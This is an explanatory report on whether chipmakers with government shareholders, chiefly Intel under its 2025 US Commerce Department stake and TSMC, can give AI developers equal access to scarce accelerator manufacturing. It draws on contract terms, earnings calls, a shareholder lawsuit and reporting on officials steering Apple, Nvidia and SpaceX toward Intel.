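# Can Chipmakers with Government Shareholders Serve All AI Developers Equally?

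## How AI developers get chips and what equal terms means

AI developers, the companies that train or run large AI models, depend on AI accelerators, which are chips for that work, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or a developer's own custom designs. Very few companies can manufacture the most advanced accelerators, and governments partly own several of those companies. The US government holds about a tenth of Intel. A Taiwanese state fund holds shares in TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the largest maker of advanced chips, and China and Japan have put public money into their own chipmakers. A "state-linked supplier" is any chip supplier in which a government or state fund holds shares, a veto or a claim on revenue.

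Governments own shares in many industrial companies without much effect on who can buy those companies' products. AI chips are a harder case because supply is short and at least one large buyer, the AI developer Anthropic, has been in open dispute with a government that owns shares in a chipmaker. Whether a supplier with a government shareholder can treat all AI developers equally depends partly on its place in the supply chain and partly on what equal treatment means.

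### From design to data centre

Nvidia and AMD design accelerators for sale but own no advanced factories, while Google and some other large users design chips for themselves. The designer sends its design to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry turns the design into masks (in effect stencils) and uses light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers, each of which yields many dies. The industry labels each generation of this process with a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer processes. TSMC's newest process in volume production is 2-nanometre.

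A processor die needs very fast memory beside it. Memory makers such as Samsung stack memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's packaging technology is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), and Intel offers a competitor, EMIB-T. After testing, the finished accelerators go into servers, many of them in the data centres of cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers.

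Each step has its own capacity limit. In July 2026, on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit customers' growth. Testing machines were also in short supply. A customer can therefore receive its wafers on time and still have no finished chips to sell. The steps also compete for the same factories. According to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the bottom dies of high-bandwidth memory stacks are made on the same 3-nanometre process used for AI processors and for chips in phones and cars.

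Foundries and sellers of finished accelerators are both merchant suppliers, meaning they sell to any customer in the market rather than producing only for themselves or an owner. TSMC, a foundry, sells manufacturing, mostly to chip designers, while Nvidia sells accelerators, mostly to cloud companies and AI developers. An accelerator may therefore pass through three allocation decisions. TSMC decides how many wafers and packages Nvidia receives, Nvidia decides which buyers receive the chips, and a cloud company decides who may rent them. A developer that only rents computing power may never deal with a foundry, and fair treatment by the foundry does not help if Nvidia or the cloud company turns the developer away.

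The developer would be worse off if Nvidia refused to sell to it. It could try to rent custom chips from a cloud company or commission its own, but those chips would come from the same factories. When asked in July about GPUs, central processors and other accelerators, Wei said that TSMC made all of them using the same kind of leading-edge technology.

### Why foundries promised not to compete with customers

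A chip designer without a factory has to show its designs to a company that has one. If that company also sells its own chips, it may learn from the designs, and in a shortage it may fill its own orders first. Competition lawyers call the second risk foreclosure, which means denying a rival an input it needs or supplying it on worse terms.

TSMC built its business on removing the motive for both. When it opened in 1987, it promised never to compete with its customers, and it still designs and sells no chips under its own name. The industry calls this the pure-play foundry model. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC credits the model with the rise of chip companies that own no factories, and says it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers that year.

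Trust also matters because customers cannot change foundries quickly. Wei said in July that choosing a foundry is not like buying milk, where a shopper can simply go to another store. The customer has to learn the process, run test chips and plan capacity with the foundry, which takes about five years. A foundry could exploit this dependence by raising prices or changing the terms. Wei told analysts that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices by four or five, because its customers would not survive. This restraint also serves TSMC's own interests, since designers deciding now where to make their chips in 2030 will look at how it treats customers who cannot easily leave. Even with this restraint, TSMC's gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026.

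A promise not to compete with customers is weaker than a promise to treat them equally, because a foundry that sells no products of its own can still favor one customer over another. TSMC made the stronger promise in April 2026, when Wei told investors that while capacity was tight, TSMC did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Outsiders can't check this because they can't see TSMC's order book. Its annual report identifies even the largest buyers only as Customer A (19% of 2025 revenue) and Customer B (17%).

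Unlike TSMC, its two main rivals, Samsung and Intel, make their own chips as well as chips for others, so their foundry customers have to rely on internal barriers and on the supplier's wish for repeat business. Still, Wei described Intel and the carmaker Tesla, which has chip factory plans of its own, as both customers and competitors of TSMC.

### How short leading-edge capacity is

When the market has spare capacity, a supplier's favouritism is mostly a nuisance, because the disfavoured customer can buy elsewhere. In a shortage, supplying more wafers to one customer leaves fewer for the others.

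TSMC held about 72% of the global foundry market in the fourth quarter of 2025 and Samsung roughly 7%, according to The Korea Herald's *AI demand chokes TSMC, gives Samsung opening*. TSMC reports a share of only 40% for 2025, up from 34% a year earlier, but of a much wider market that includes packaging, testing, mask-making and all non-memory companies that make their own chips. Neither figure is specific to the most advanced chips. The Korea Herald describes production below 5 nanometres as effectively a duopoly of TSMC and Samsung, while The Daily Upside's *Brightening Prospects for Intel’s Foundry Drive Stock Gains* counts three companies capable of mass production, including Intel. Intel can make such chips but makes them mostly for itself, and its foundry unit lost $2.4 billion on sales of $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Two is therefore the more accurate count for an AI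 developer that needs an outside factory now.

Unnamed industry sources told The Korea Herald that TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity was effectively full through 2028, with orders from companies including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Apple. Before construction began on an Arizona factory due around 2030, customers had reportedly reserved most of its capacity. In July, when an analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometre and finer processes exceeded supply by 30% to 50%, TSMC's Wei would not give a number but called the gap "very big". He expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but could not rule out a dip before then.

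Rißka argues in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that Samsung and Intel will not be able to make up for TSMC's limited capacity for years, because Samsung missed its chance to expand and Intel postponed its expansion. Even so, Samsung is winning orders from companies that cannot get enough from TSMC. Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, also expects a prolonged shortage in memory and packaging.

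TSMC is building quickly, with nearly 25 construction projects under way by October (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026) and planned capital spending of $60–64 billion for the year (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). New 3-nanometre factories should start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027 and in Arizona in the third quarter, with more following in Japan and Taiwan in 2028. TSMC also expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027 (聯合新聞網, *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看*, 2026). Still, a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output. A customer that lost its allocation and had to wait for a factory not yet begun would wait three to five years, or several generations of AI models.

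### Five parts of equal terms

Merchant neutrality means serving customers on commercial grounds alone, without favouring or penalising any of them because of the supplier's owners or their politics. A supplier can depart from it in several ways without refusing outright to sell.

| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | Will the supplier take the company as a customer at all? |
| Price | Do customers with similar orders pay similar prices? |
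| Place in the queue | In a shortage, who gets wafers, packages or finished chips first? |
| Technical support | Do customers get equally early and equally good help with their designs? |
| Confidentiality | Do designs, volumes and launch plans stay hidden from rivals and from the supplier's owners? |

Acceptance is the easiest part to observe, since a rejected customer can complain in public. Prices are harder to observe because they are in private contracts. A customer's place in the queue, which is decided through what the industry calls capacity allocation, probably matters most at present, and it depends heavily on judgement. In Wei's account, TSMC collects forecasts from its customers and from the cloud companies behind them, then discounts them because every chief executive is optimistic. Each customer tells him the truth, he said, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC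 also checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and the racks, to make sure that its chips will not sit in storage, and it works with customers to balance the supply of different kinds of processor.

All of this is sensible, and a private company with no government ties would do much the same. But it lets a supplier cut a customer's allocation by saying it doubts the customer's forecast, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was commercial or political.

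Technical support is easy to overlook, but customers at the leading edge depend on the foundry for design kits, tested building blocks and engineers who help find faults. Slow answers could set a company back a product generation even if the foundry never refused it anything. One sign of how TSMC treats customers who turn to a competitor came in October, when an analyst asked whether it would help those who had chosen Intel's packaging if Intel could not deliver enough. Wei hinted that it would but did not commit to it, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

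TSMC allows only authorised staff to see a given customer's engineering and production data. Besides seeing chip designs, a foundry may know its customers' product plans for several years ahead and inspect the data centres where the chips will go, so it can know a good deal about what each AI developer intends to do. Whether a government shareholder could ask for any of this information depends on the terms of its stake and on the law.

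### What does not count as a breach

Private suppliers do not treat all customers identically either. Large buyers get better prices, early partners help shape a new process and get first access to it, and buyers who pay in advance get capacity that others do not. The newsletter TechSoda found in TSMC's filing for 2024 that customers paid the company NT$291.1 billion that year to secure future capacity, equal to about a tenth of its annual revenue. A young AI developer without that kind of cash may face higher prices, longer waits and worse support, even if no government is involved.

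The test of equal terms is whether a chipmaker's tie to a state changes which customers it serves and how well. The ideal check would compare two customers with similar size, orders and prepayments that differ only in their standing with that government. Contracts are secret, so this is rarely possible, and the available evidence is mostly indirect, such as a change in treatment soon after a political event or a deal that follows an official's public demand.

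Legal restrictions should be considered separately. If export law forbids every supplier to sell to a certain buyer, a state-linked supplier must refuse the order, just as a wholly private one must. The buyer still cannot get the chips, but the government's shareholding is not the cause.

### Four ways a government can act on a supplier

Ownership is the most visible of the four. Shares usually carry votes and sometimes a seat on the board. A passive stake has no board seat and limits how the holder may vote. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy new shares at a fixed price if stated conditions are met, and a golden share lets a government veto certain decisions however small its holding. These rights are generally disclosed in company filings. They tend to concern large matters such as mergers or the sale of a factory, and seldom cover how the next quarter's wafers are divided among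 customers.

Conditions on a grant or loan can affect more of the business, including where a factory stands, what it makes and whom it serves. A company that has spent the money also has reason to keep the funder satisfied. Companies don't always disclose government support. Wei said in July that TSMC had government support too, "although we don't announce it", but didn't say what kind.

Governments have power over suppliers whether or not they own shares in them. They license exports, can exclude a company from public contracts, and in some countries can issue priority-rated orders, which a supplier must by law fill before its other orders. A regulator that is also a shareholder has two interests in the same decision, and may disclose only one of them when it publishes its reasons.

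Informal persuasion is the hardest form of influence to trace, and it can be directed at customers instead of the supplier. The Daily Upside reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick urged companies to work with Intel after the government had become a shareholder. Such conversations don't oblige Intel to treat anyone unequally, but a buyer may wonder whether refusing would hurt its other dealings with the government.

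## The terms of the US government's stake in Intel

The US Commerce Department became a shareholder in Intel in August 2025, under a contract that Intel published three days after signing it. The contract sets how many shares the government receives, how it must vote them and when it may sell them. It has no rules about which customers Intel serves. Judging whether the stake could affect an AI developer's access to Intel's factories therefore also requires looking at the grants behind the shares and at a lawsuit that has made some of the talks public.

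### How grants became shares

The money came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, a US law that set aside more than $52 billion to support domestic chipmaking. Intel was its largest beneficiary, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), Intel shareholder Richard Paisner's court filing challenging the government's stake. In November 2024 Intel signed a grant agreement with the Commerce Department worth up to $7.8 billion for factories in four states. Commerce would pay as Intel reached construction milestones. Intel had also won about $3 billion under the Secure Enclave programme, which pays it to make and package chips in a special facility. The chips are for defence and intelligence uses, including classified projects. No other company has received a Secure Enclave award.

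President Donald Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing" in a speech to Congress in March 2025. His administration then held back the unpaid grants while it sought new terms, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?* By the end of June, Intel had received $2.2 billion for its factories and had applied for another $850 million it had already earned.

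Under the contract of 22 August, the government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion in exchange for new shares and a warrant, both issued to the Commerce Department. All the money came from awards that Intel had already won, with $5.695 billion from the rest of the factory grants and $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave. Intel nevertheless announced the deal as an $8.9 billion government investment in its stock.

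When the deal closed on 27 August, the two sides amended the grant agreement to ease Intel's conditions, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 29 August. The amendment removed the milestones, the requirement to give the government part of each project's cash flow above set thresholds, and most other restrictions. Intel still may not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks, and it faces limits on expanding its factories in certain foreign countries and on joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities. If it breaks these rules, Commerce may be able to demand some of the money back. The government therefore kept some power over where Intel builds and whom it works with, but it would have this power through the grants even without the shares.

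### How many shares the government holds

The government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of Intel, for a total of $8.87 billion, an average of $20.47 a share. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion shortly afterwards, or roughly $25 each, so the government received them at a discount of about a fifth even if the grants count as payment.

Intel put more than a third of the shares into escrow, to be released only if certain payments arrive.

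| Part of the deal | Shares | What the government provides | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered on 27 August 2025 | 274.6 million | $5.695 billion in factory grants | $20.74 |
| Held in escrow | 158.7 million | $3.175 billion in Secure Enclave payments, as it makes them | $20.00 |
| Total | 433.3 million | $8.870 billion | $20.47 |
| Warrant for further shares | 240.5 million | Nothing unless Intel's share of its foundry business falls below 51% | $20.00 |

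One share leaves escrow for each $20 of Secure Enclave money. The Commerce Department has no ownership, voting or economic rights in a share until it leaves escrow.

The 9.9% figure also slightly overstates the government's stake. Bloomberg Law's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025) gives it as a share of Intel's "fully diluted" stock, which normally includes shares a company may have to issue later. Paisner describes it as 9.9% of the shares outstanding in June 2025, before the deal. The arithmetic fits Paisner's version, since 433,323,000 is exactly 9.9% of 4,377,000,000. With the new shares added to that total, the government's portion is 9.0%. It was just under 6% at closing, counting only the shares that Intel had delivered by then.

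Any growth in the holding since then depends on how much Secure Enclave money the government has paid. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* put the holding at 433.3 million shares on 20 March 2026 and valued it at $27.1 billion, using a later share price of $62.54. That count includes the escrowed shares, and the government would own all of them only if it had made every Secure Enclave payment. At the same price, the shares delivered at closing would be worth $17.2 billion. Unless Commerce has sold some, its holding is between 274.6 million and 433.3 million shares.

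Intel has also been issuing stock to others, which lowers the government's percentage without changing its number of shares. Four days before the government's deal, Intel agreed to sell new shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank. In August 2026 it was preparing a further $20 billion stock sale, and the government chose not to take part, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale*.

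The contract also covers Secure Enclave money that is never paid. When the payment period ends, Commerce receives half of the shares still in escrow for free, and Intel cancels the rest. For example, if $1 billion went unpaid, 50 million shares would remain in escrow, and the government would get 25 million of them. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 25 August, this applies whatever the reason for the missing payment, so the government would apparently receive the shares even if it had chosen not to pay.

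The government could gain financially by not paying. For each escrowed share, it can pay $20 and get the whole share, or pay nothing and get half, so paying is financially better only if the share price is above $40. The price was about $25 when the two sides signed and well above $40 in late 2026, so for now the government has no financial incentive to withhold payment. The incentive was probably never very strong, because stopping payment would also put the government's supply of defence chips at risk.

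### The warrant on the foundry business

The warrant lets the government buy another 240.5 million shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. It expires in August 2030. Intel can reorganise internally without triggering it, for example by moving the factories into a subsidiary it still owns.

If the government used the warrant, Intel would owe it the difference between the market price and $20 on every share, and could choose to pay in cash or stock. At $62.54 a share, Intel would owe about $10.2 billion in cash or 164 million new shares. Giving up control of the foundry would therefore cost Intel more as its share price rises.

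This clause probably affects foundry customers more directly than anything else in the contract. Because Intel also makes its own chips, its foundry customers face a conflict of interest that TSMC's do not. Selling the foundry or spinning it off would remove that conflict. The warrant does not forbid a separation, and Intel could still sell up to 49% of the business to outside investors, perhaps including customers. But a full separation before August 2030 would mean a very large payment to the government.

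The clause is probably meant to keep Intel committed to manufacturing. Intel had been losing a lot of money and US officials worried about depending on factories in Taiwan, so they had reason to fear that a new owner would run the foundry down. For an AI developer considering Intel as a supplier, the clause makes the foundry more likely to survive as part of Intel, but it also makes the conflict of interest more likely to last.

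### Voting and resale

The contract requires Commerce to cast most of the government's votes for every director and proposal that Intel's board recommends, and against any that the board does not. Commerce has no seat on the board, so the stake is passive in the ordinary sense. If anything, the arrangement strengthens Intel's directors, who can count on a large block of votes in any dispute with other shareholders.

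Commerce may vote as it likes in three situations. The first is a vote on an action by Intel that would break the contract or the warrant, and the second is a vote that would seriously damage Intel's ability to carry out its duties under them. Both are fairly narrow. The third is any vote that would end or "materially and adversely impact" Intel's relationship with the federal government, including any of its departments. Commerce also never has to vote in a way that would break the law.

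The exception for Intel's relationship with the government could matter to customers. Shareholders could, for example, propose that Intel serve every lawful customer, including companies in dispute with a federal agency. Commerce could then argue that the policy would harm Intel's relations with that agency and vote against it, even if the board supported it. The clause does not name anyone to decide whether a proposal qualifies, so a disagreement would go to one of two federal courts in Washington. Still, shareholders rarely vote on such policies.

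The government's influence over Intel seems to extend beyond its formal rights. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, sought the administration's blessing for the 2026 share sale, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved of the idea, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Semafor. The voting and resale clauses did not require Tan to ask. The episode is weak evidence of political control, however, because a chief executive might well consult any large shareholder before issuing $20 billion of stock.

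The Commerce Department could not sell any shares for the first year. Since 27 August 2026 it has been able to sell them, but only in broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many investors, or in similar public auctions. It therefore can't sell its whole stake privately to one company, such as an AI developer that wanted influence over its supplier. It may also use the shares as security for a loan.

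### What the contract leaves open for customers

None of Intel's promises in the contract concern how it treats customers. It does not have to offer them equal prices or equal priority, which competition authorities sometimes require of merging companies. The contract also does not let Commerce choose who gets wafers. Officials can still ask Intel to help one company or turn another away, but Intel can refuse. A customer who suspected favouritism could not sue under the contract, because only Intel and Commerce can enforce it, apart from some rights for later holders of the shares.

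Intel also said the government would have no information rights, in a press release quoted by Ars Technica's *Intel details everything that could go wrong with US taking a 10%*. This is broadly consistent with the contract, though Intel must supply documents that Commerce reasonably requests to resell its Intel shares without registering them. The requirement exists to satisfy securities law, and Intel can meet much of it with its public filings. Commerce would be unlikely to obtain a customer's chip designs or launch plans this way.

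Neither Intel nor the government has published the terms of the Secure Enclave award, and when Paisner requested the documents, Intel declined, citing confidentiality. The terms could reserve factory space for defence chips or give them priority in a shortage, which might leave less capacity for commercial customers. Intel would then be favouring the government's orders, not necessarily one AI developer over another. But the effect on a customer waiting for wafers could be much the same, and the customer might never learn the reason.

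Commerce can also amend the contract without Intel's consent if a new federal law requires it, so Congress could add obligations to the arrangement, including some towards customers.

Intel warned investors in its Form 8-K of 25 August that the deal could hurt its business. It said the government might become its largest shareholder, with interests different from those of other shareholders and additional power over the laws that affect the company. It also said that customers, suppliers and foreign governments, among others, might react badly. Sales outside the United States made up 76% of Intel's revenue in 2024, and Intel warned that having the US government as a major shareholder could bring new restrictions abroad, for example under foreign subsidy laws.

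Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the lists are not forecasts. But Intel's worry about customers is reasonable, because the possibility that Washington interferes with Intel's orders may be enough to make a foreign AI developer prefer another supplier. Intel did not list the risk that officials might try to influence which customers it serves.

### Paisner's lawsuit

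Paisner sued Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department on 5 March 2026 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. Most of his claims are derivative, meaning he brings them on Intel's behalf. He argues that no law allows the government to take shares in exchange for CHIPS Act grants, and that the directors failed in their duties by agreeing to the deal. He wants the court to cancel the shares and the warrant and to award damages.

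Most of the material from Intel's board records was blacked out in the public version of his complaint. The technology magazine WIRED reported many of the missing details in November 2026, after the court papers became available without those redactions. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's report.

On 18 August 2025, four days before the deal, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro called Intel's chief financial officer. According to Intel's notes of the call, Shapiro told him not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said that Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. Intel's directors then received a summary of the call, in which Shapiro accepted that they could reject the offer but warned that doing so would "have consequences" he could not predict. He also urged them to consider the "benefits of having a friend in this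 administration", according to court papers quoted by the Los Angeles Times.

According to Attack of the Fanboy's paraphrase of the company's notes, Shapiro told Intel to think about how the administration could help it, including with customers. This is the only part of the reported conversation that bears directly on Intel's foundry business. He seems to have been offering to help Intel find buyers, which officials later did. In the reported passages, he doesn't ask Intel to favour or refuse any particular customer.

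These are one side's notes of a phone call, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to WIRED's questions about them. But Intel's staff wrote them at the time, months before Paisner sued, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a threat to their own company. The minutes of a board meeting on 20 August also record the directors' doubts, describing the economic terms as "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The board approved the deal two days later.

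Paisner draws much stronger conclusions, which the court has not yet tested. He calls the government's conduct extortion and alleges that the directors gave in partly to protect themselves. Trump publicly demanded on 7 August that Tan resign over his investments in China, and Paisner argues that the other directors feared similar attacks. He also alleges that Tan and Trump in effect settled the deal when they met at the White House on 11 August. Trump has said that he proposed the 10% stake at that meeting and that Tan agreed to consider it. However, neither Tan's letter to the board about his talks in Washington nor Trump's posts just after the meeting mentioned a stake.

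Intel's lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the case. They say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants, and describe the result as mutually beneficial, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Team’s Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court*. Intel has also argued that the deal was legal and "aligns the U.S. government with Intel". The Commerce Department defends the deal by citing wording in the CHIPS Act that lets it enter into such transactions "as may be necessary".

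Some evidence supports Intel's account. Intel received the full $5.695 billion five days after signing, although by the end of June it had applied for only $850 million in grants it had earned but not been paid. Much of the rest had depended on milestones that it no longer had to meet. The directors may also have negotiated a smaller warrant. The Los Angeles Times column describes a draft of 20 August with warrants for a further 9.9% of Intel, about twice the final amount, though the column presents the board as having accepted the government's terms.

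This weakens Paisner's claim that Intel got nothing meaningful in return, but it does not address his complaint about pressure. The same administration that offered to release the money early had been holding it back. Intel was negotiating with a government that controlled its grants, had publicly attacked its chief executive and could affect its business in many other ways. A company in that position might accept terms it would have refused from a private investor. It might also listen carefully to later requests from the same officials, including ones about customers, even though the contract gives them no right to make demands.

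On 10 April 2026 the Commerce Department moved the case to the federal district court in Delaware, as Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports. A hearing is due on 10 December. If Paisner wins, the government could lose its shares, votes and warrant, which would make it cheaper for Intel to separate its foundry. The government could still regulate Intel, buy its defence chips and encourage other companies to become its customers.

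## How US officials helped Intel win foundry customers

While the US government was becoming an Intel shareholder, its officials were also urging Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX to use Intel's factories. All three have since made agreements with Intel. Much of what is known about these approaches comes from The Wall Street Journal, especially *The White House Made Fixing Intel Its Pet Project. It's Working* (2026), and from other outlets' summaries of its reporting.

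### The approaches to Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX

In August 2025 Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington to argue against a proposed 100% tariff on imported semiconductors. Trump and Lutnick used the meetings to urge him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks*, a summary of the Journal's account. Apple won an exemption from the tariff after pledging to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, although it had already planned many of those investments.

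No reporting so far shows that the exemption depended on an order for Intel, and the first reports of a deal between the two companies came nine months later. But Cook was asking for something very valuable from the same people who were recommending Intel, so he had reason to take their suggestion seriously even if nobody made it a condition.

Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel shares and to develop processors with it. Intel was also seeking money from Apple that month, and Fortune (2025) cited a technology consultant's view that a partnership would earn Apple "brownie points" with the administration. Swanson reported in *How Lutnick is using government power* that some other companies worried they might have to do business with Intel on unprofitable terms. Lutnick could threaten tariffs, halt grants and withhold export licences, and some executives were afraid to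 lobby the administration in case it demanded something in return.

The government's support did not bring quick orders. In January 2026, Intel still had no major customer for 14A, the manufacturing process that will follow its current 18A, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Mint. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that yields, the proportion of working chips on each wafer, were below his expectations.

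In April Intel joined Terafab, Elon Musk's plan to build chip factories in Texas for his own companies. Musk then said Tesla would use Intel's 14A chip technology there. The Indian Express' *Intel lands Tesla as first major customer for 14A chip technology* describes this as a breakthrough for Intel. Tan had warned that Intel would leave chip manufacturing if it could not find an outside customer.

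On 5 May, Bloomberg's *Apple Weighs Using Intel, Samsung to Build Device Processors* (2026) described Apple's talks with the two chipmakers as exploratory, with no orders so far. On 8 May, the Journal reported that Apple and Intel had reached a preliminary deal after more than a year of intensive talks. Lutnick had met repeatedly with Cook, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to encourage them to work with Intel, according to CNA's *Apple, Intel reach preliminary chip-making deal, WSJ reports*. Engadget's *Intel has reportedly signed a preliminary deal to produce chips for Apple* says Trump also argued Intel's case to Cook at the White House.

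Trump announced the Apple agreement on 18 June, posting that Apple would work with Intel "to design and build its Chips in America". Intel declined to comment, Chan reports in *Intel shares soar after Trump says it struck Apple chip deal*. Trump probably overstated Intel's role, because Apple designs its own processors and the reported talks were about manufacturing them.

### Investments, joint products and manufacturing orders

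An investor in Intel provides cash and does not have to buy chips. In a joint product, Intel and a partner combine their technology, and both hope to profit from the result. A customer that places a manufacturing order gives Intel its own design and joins the queue for Intel's factories. Equal treatment of AI developers mainly concerns manufacturing and packaging orders.

| Company | Agreement with Intel | Type | What remains open |
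|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5 billion of shares, and joint processors for PCs and data centres (September 2025) | Investment and joint product | Whether Intel will make any of Nvidia's own chips |
| SpaceX and Tesla | Use of Intel's 14A process at Terafab (April 2026) | Technology partnership | Licence terms, Intel's role and firm commitments |
| Apple | Some chips for Macs and iPhones (reported May 2026) | Preliminary manufacturing deal | Which chips, how many and when |
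| Unnamed customer | Chips on 18A-P, a refined version of 18A (November 2026) | Manufacturing order | The customer's identity and the size of the order |
| Microsoft | Packaging for its own chips, and several years' supply of Intel's Xeon server processors (November 2026) | Packaging order and product purchase | Which chips Intel will package, volumes and dates |

Nvidia's deal did the least for Intel's foundry. Intel (2025) said in a results statement that money from Nvidia, SoftBank and the US government had strengthened its balance sheet. Nvidia had sold a quarter of its Intel shares by the end of September 2026, according to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026).

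Apple's order could be small at first. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon expected short runs of lower-priority chips, perhaps for cheaper computers, according to Axios' *Intel shares surge 11% after Trump touts deal with Apple* (2026). The Journal later reported that Apple planned to use Intel for Mac and iPhone chips but would still depend on TSMC for most of its custom processors.

Tan announced the 18A-P customer at a conference on 18 November, but Intel has not named the company. It may be Apple or Nvidia. ABC Money notes that it could also be Microsoft, since trade reports in October 2025 said Intel was making Microsoft's Maia 2 AI accelerator on 18A or 18A-P. If so, the announcement may only have formalised an older arrangement.

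Intel (2026) reported foundry revenue of $6.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but subtracted $6.3 billion for sales between its own divisions. If nearly all of those internal sales were the foundry's, outside customers paid it only about $0.4 billion. Intel therefore has had few outside customers to favour or neglect.

### Intel's briefings to the Commerce Department

Tan goes to Washington about once a month to meet Commerce officials, and he regularly updates Lutnick on Intel's operations and its search for customers. The officials in charge of chip policy also get a quarterly briefing on Intel's new processes and technology. The Journal reported these details in its July article, according to a summary by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 (Anue). eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026) also describes regular contact between Commerce and Intel's executives,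 and says officials were closely following Intel's progress in advanced packaging.

Intel had said that the government's stake would carry no information rights. The briefings do not contradict this, because an information right is a power to demand information, and Intel can still share it voluntarily. But because of the briefings, an AI developer that read only the contract would probably underestimate how much Commerce knows.

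Intel insists that its turnaround is independently run, according to *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run* (Yu, 2026). That may well be true of its business decisions, but officials can learn about a decision without taking part in it. A company that relies on officials to find customers can hardly avoid discussing customers with them.

It is not publicly known whether Tan names the companies he is negotiating with or describes only general progress. Even a brief update could reveal much about an AI developer designing its own accelerator. Its choice of process would indicate roughly when the chip might appear, because Intel began early production on 18A-P in June 2026 but won't begin on 14A until 2027. Officials could estimate the maximum number of accelerators from the wafers it reserved, and narrow that estimate using its packaging order. They might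 also learn before Nvidia or TSMC did that the developer planned to rely less on them.

Commerce could use such knowledge when it controls exports or negotiates over tariffs. For example, an official who knew that a developer urgently needed Intel's capacity would know how much pressure the developer could withstand in an unrelated dispute. No evidence has emerged that anyone has used Intel's briefings in this way. The confidentiality clauses normally found in foundry contracts might stop Intel from identifying a customer without its consent, but not necessarily from giving totals or describing a customer without naming it. Intel has so few outside customers that officials could often guess the name.

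### Terafab and xAI

Musk's SpaceX is an AI developer as well as a rocket company. It merged with xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in early 2026, and its AI unit now contains both xAI and the social network X, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). SpaceX also leases computing power to Anthropic, a rival AI developer, in a deal that TechInsights (2026) values at $45 billion.

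Terafab would combine chip manufacturing, packaging and testing on one site. Musk's companies plan one type of chip for Tesla's cars and robots and another for SpaceX's orbital data centres. According to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, construction began in October 2026 in Grimes County, Texas, with $16.8 billion planned for the first phase and between $55 billion and $119 billion for the whole project. According to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Jumps Overnight*, the companies hope to make a test chip around May or June 2027 and start volume production in the third quarter of 2028.

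The legal commitments are much looser than the announcements. In the filing for its stock market listing, quoted by Electrek (2026), SpaceX described only "a general framework" with Tesla and warned that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project. Leaving would also cost SpaceX little at first. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, put the immediate cost of ending its local tax agreement at $10 million.

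Intel's role is uncertain too. It is generally understood to be licensing 14A to Terafab, but the terms are secret, and it may or may not help start production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*. Musk has also held talks with TSMC, which would probably bring its own process if it joined. Tan said in October that Intel would stay. Musk insisted his companies would build and run the factory themselves, while TSMC's Wei said TSMC would have to run any factory it took part in.

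If Terafab succeeds, xAI will have a chip supply that its rivals lack. The factory is meant to serve only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*. This exclusivity would not in itself breach merchant neutrality, because any AI developer may build a factory for its own use. A better test of Intel's neutrality is whether it would license 14A to OpenAI or Google on similar terms. No other AI developer is known to have asked for such a license, and few could afford such a factory.

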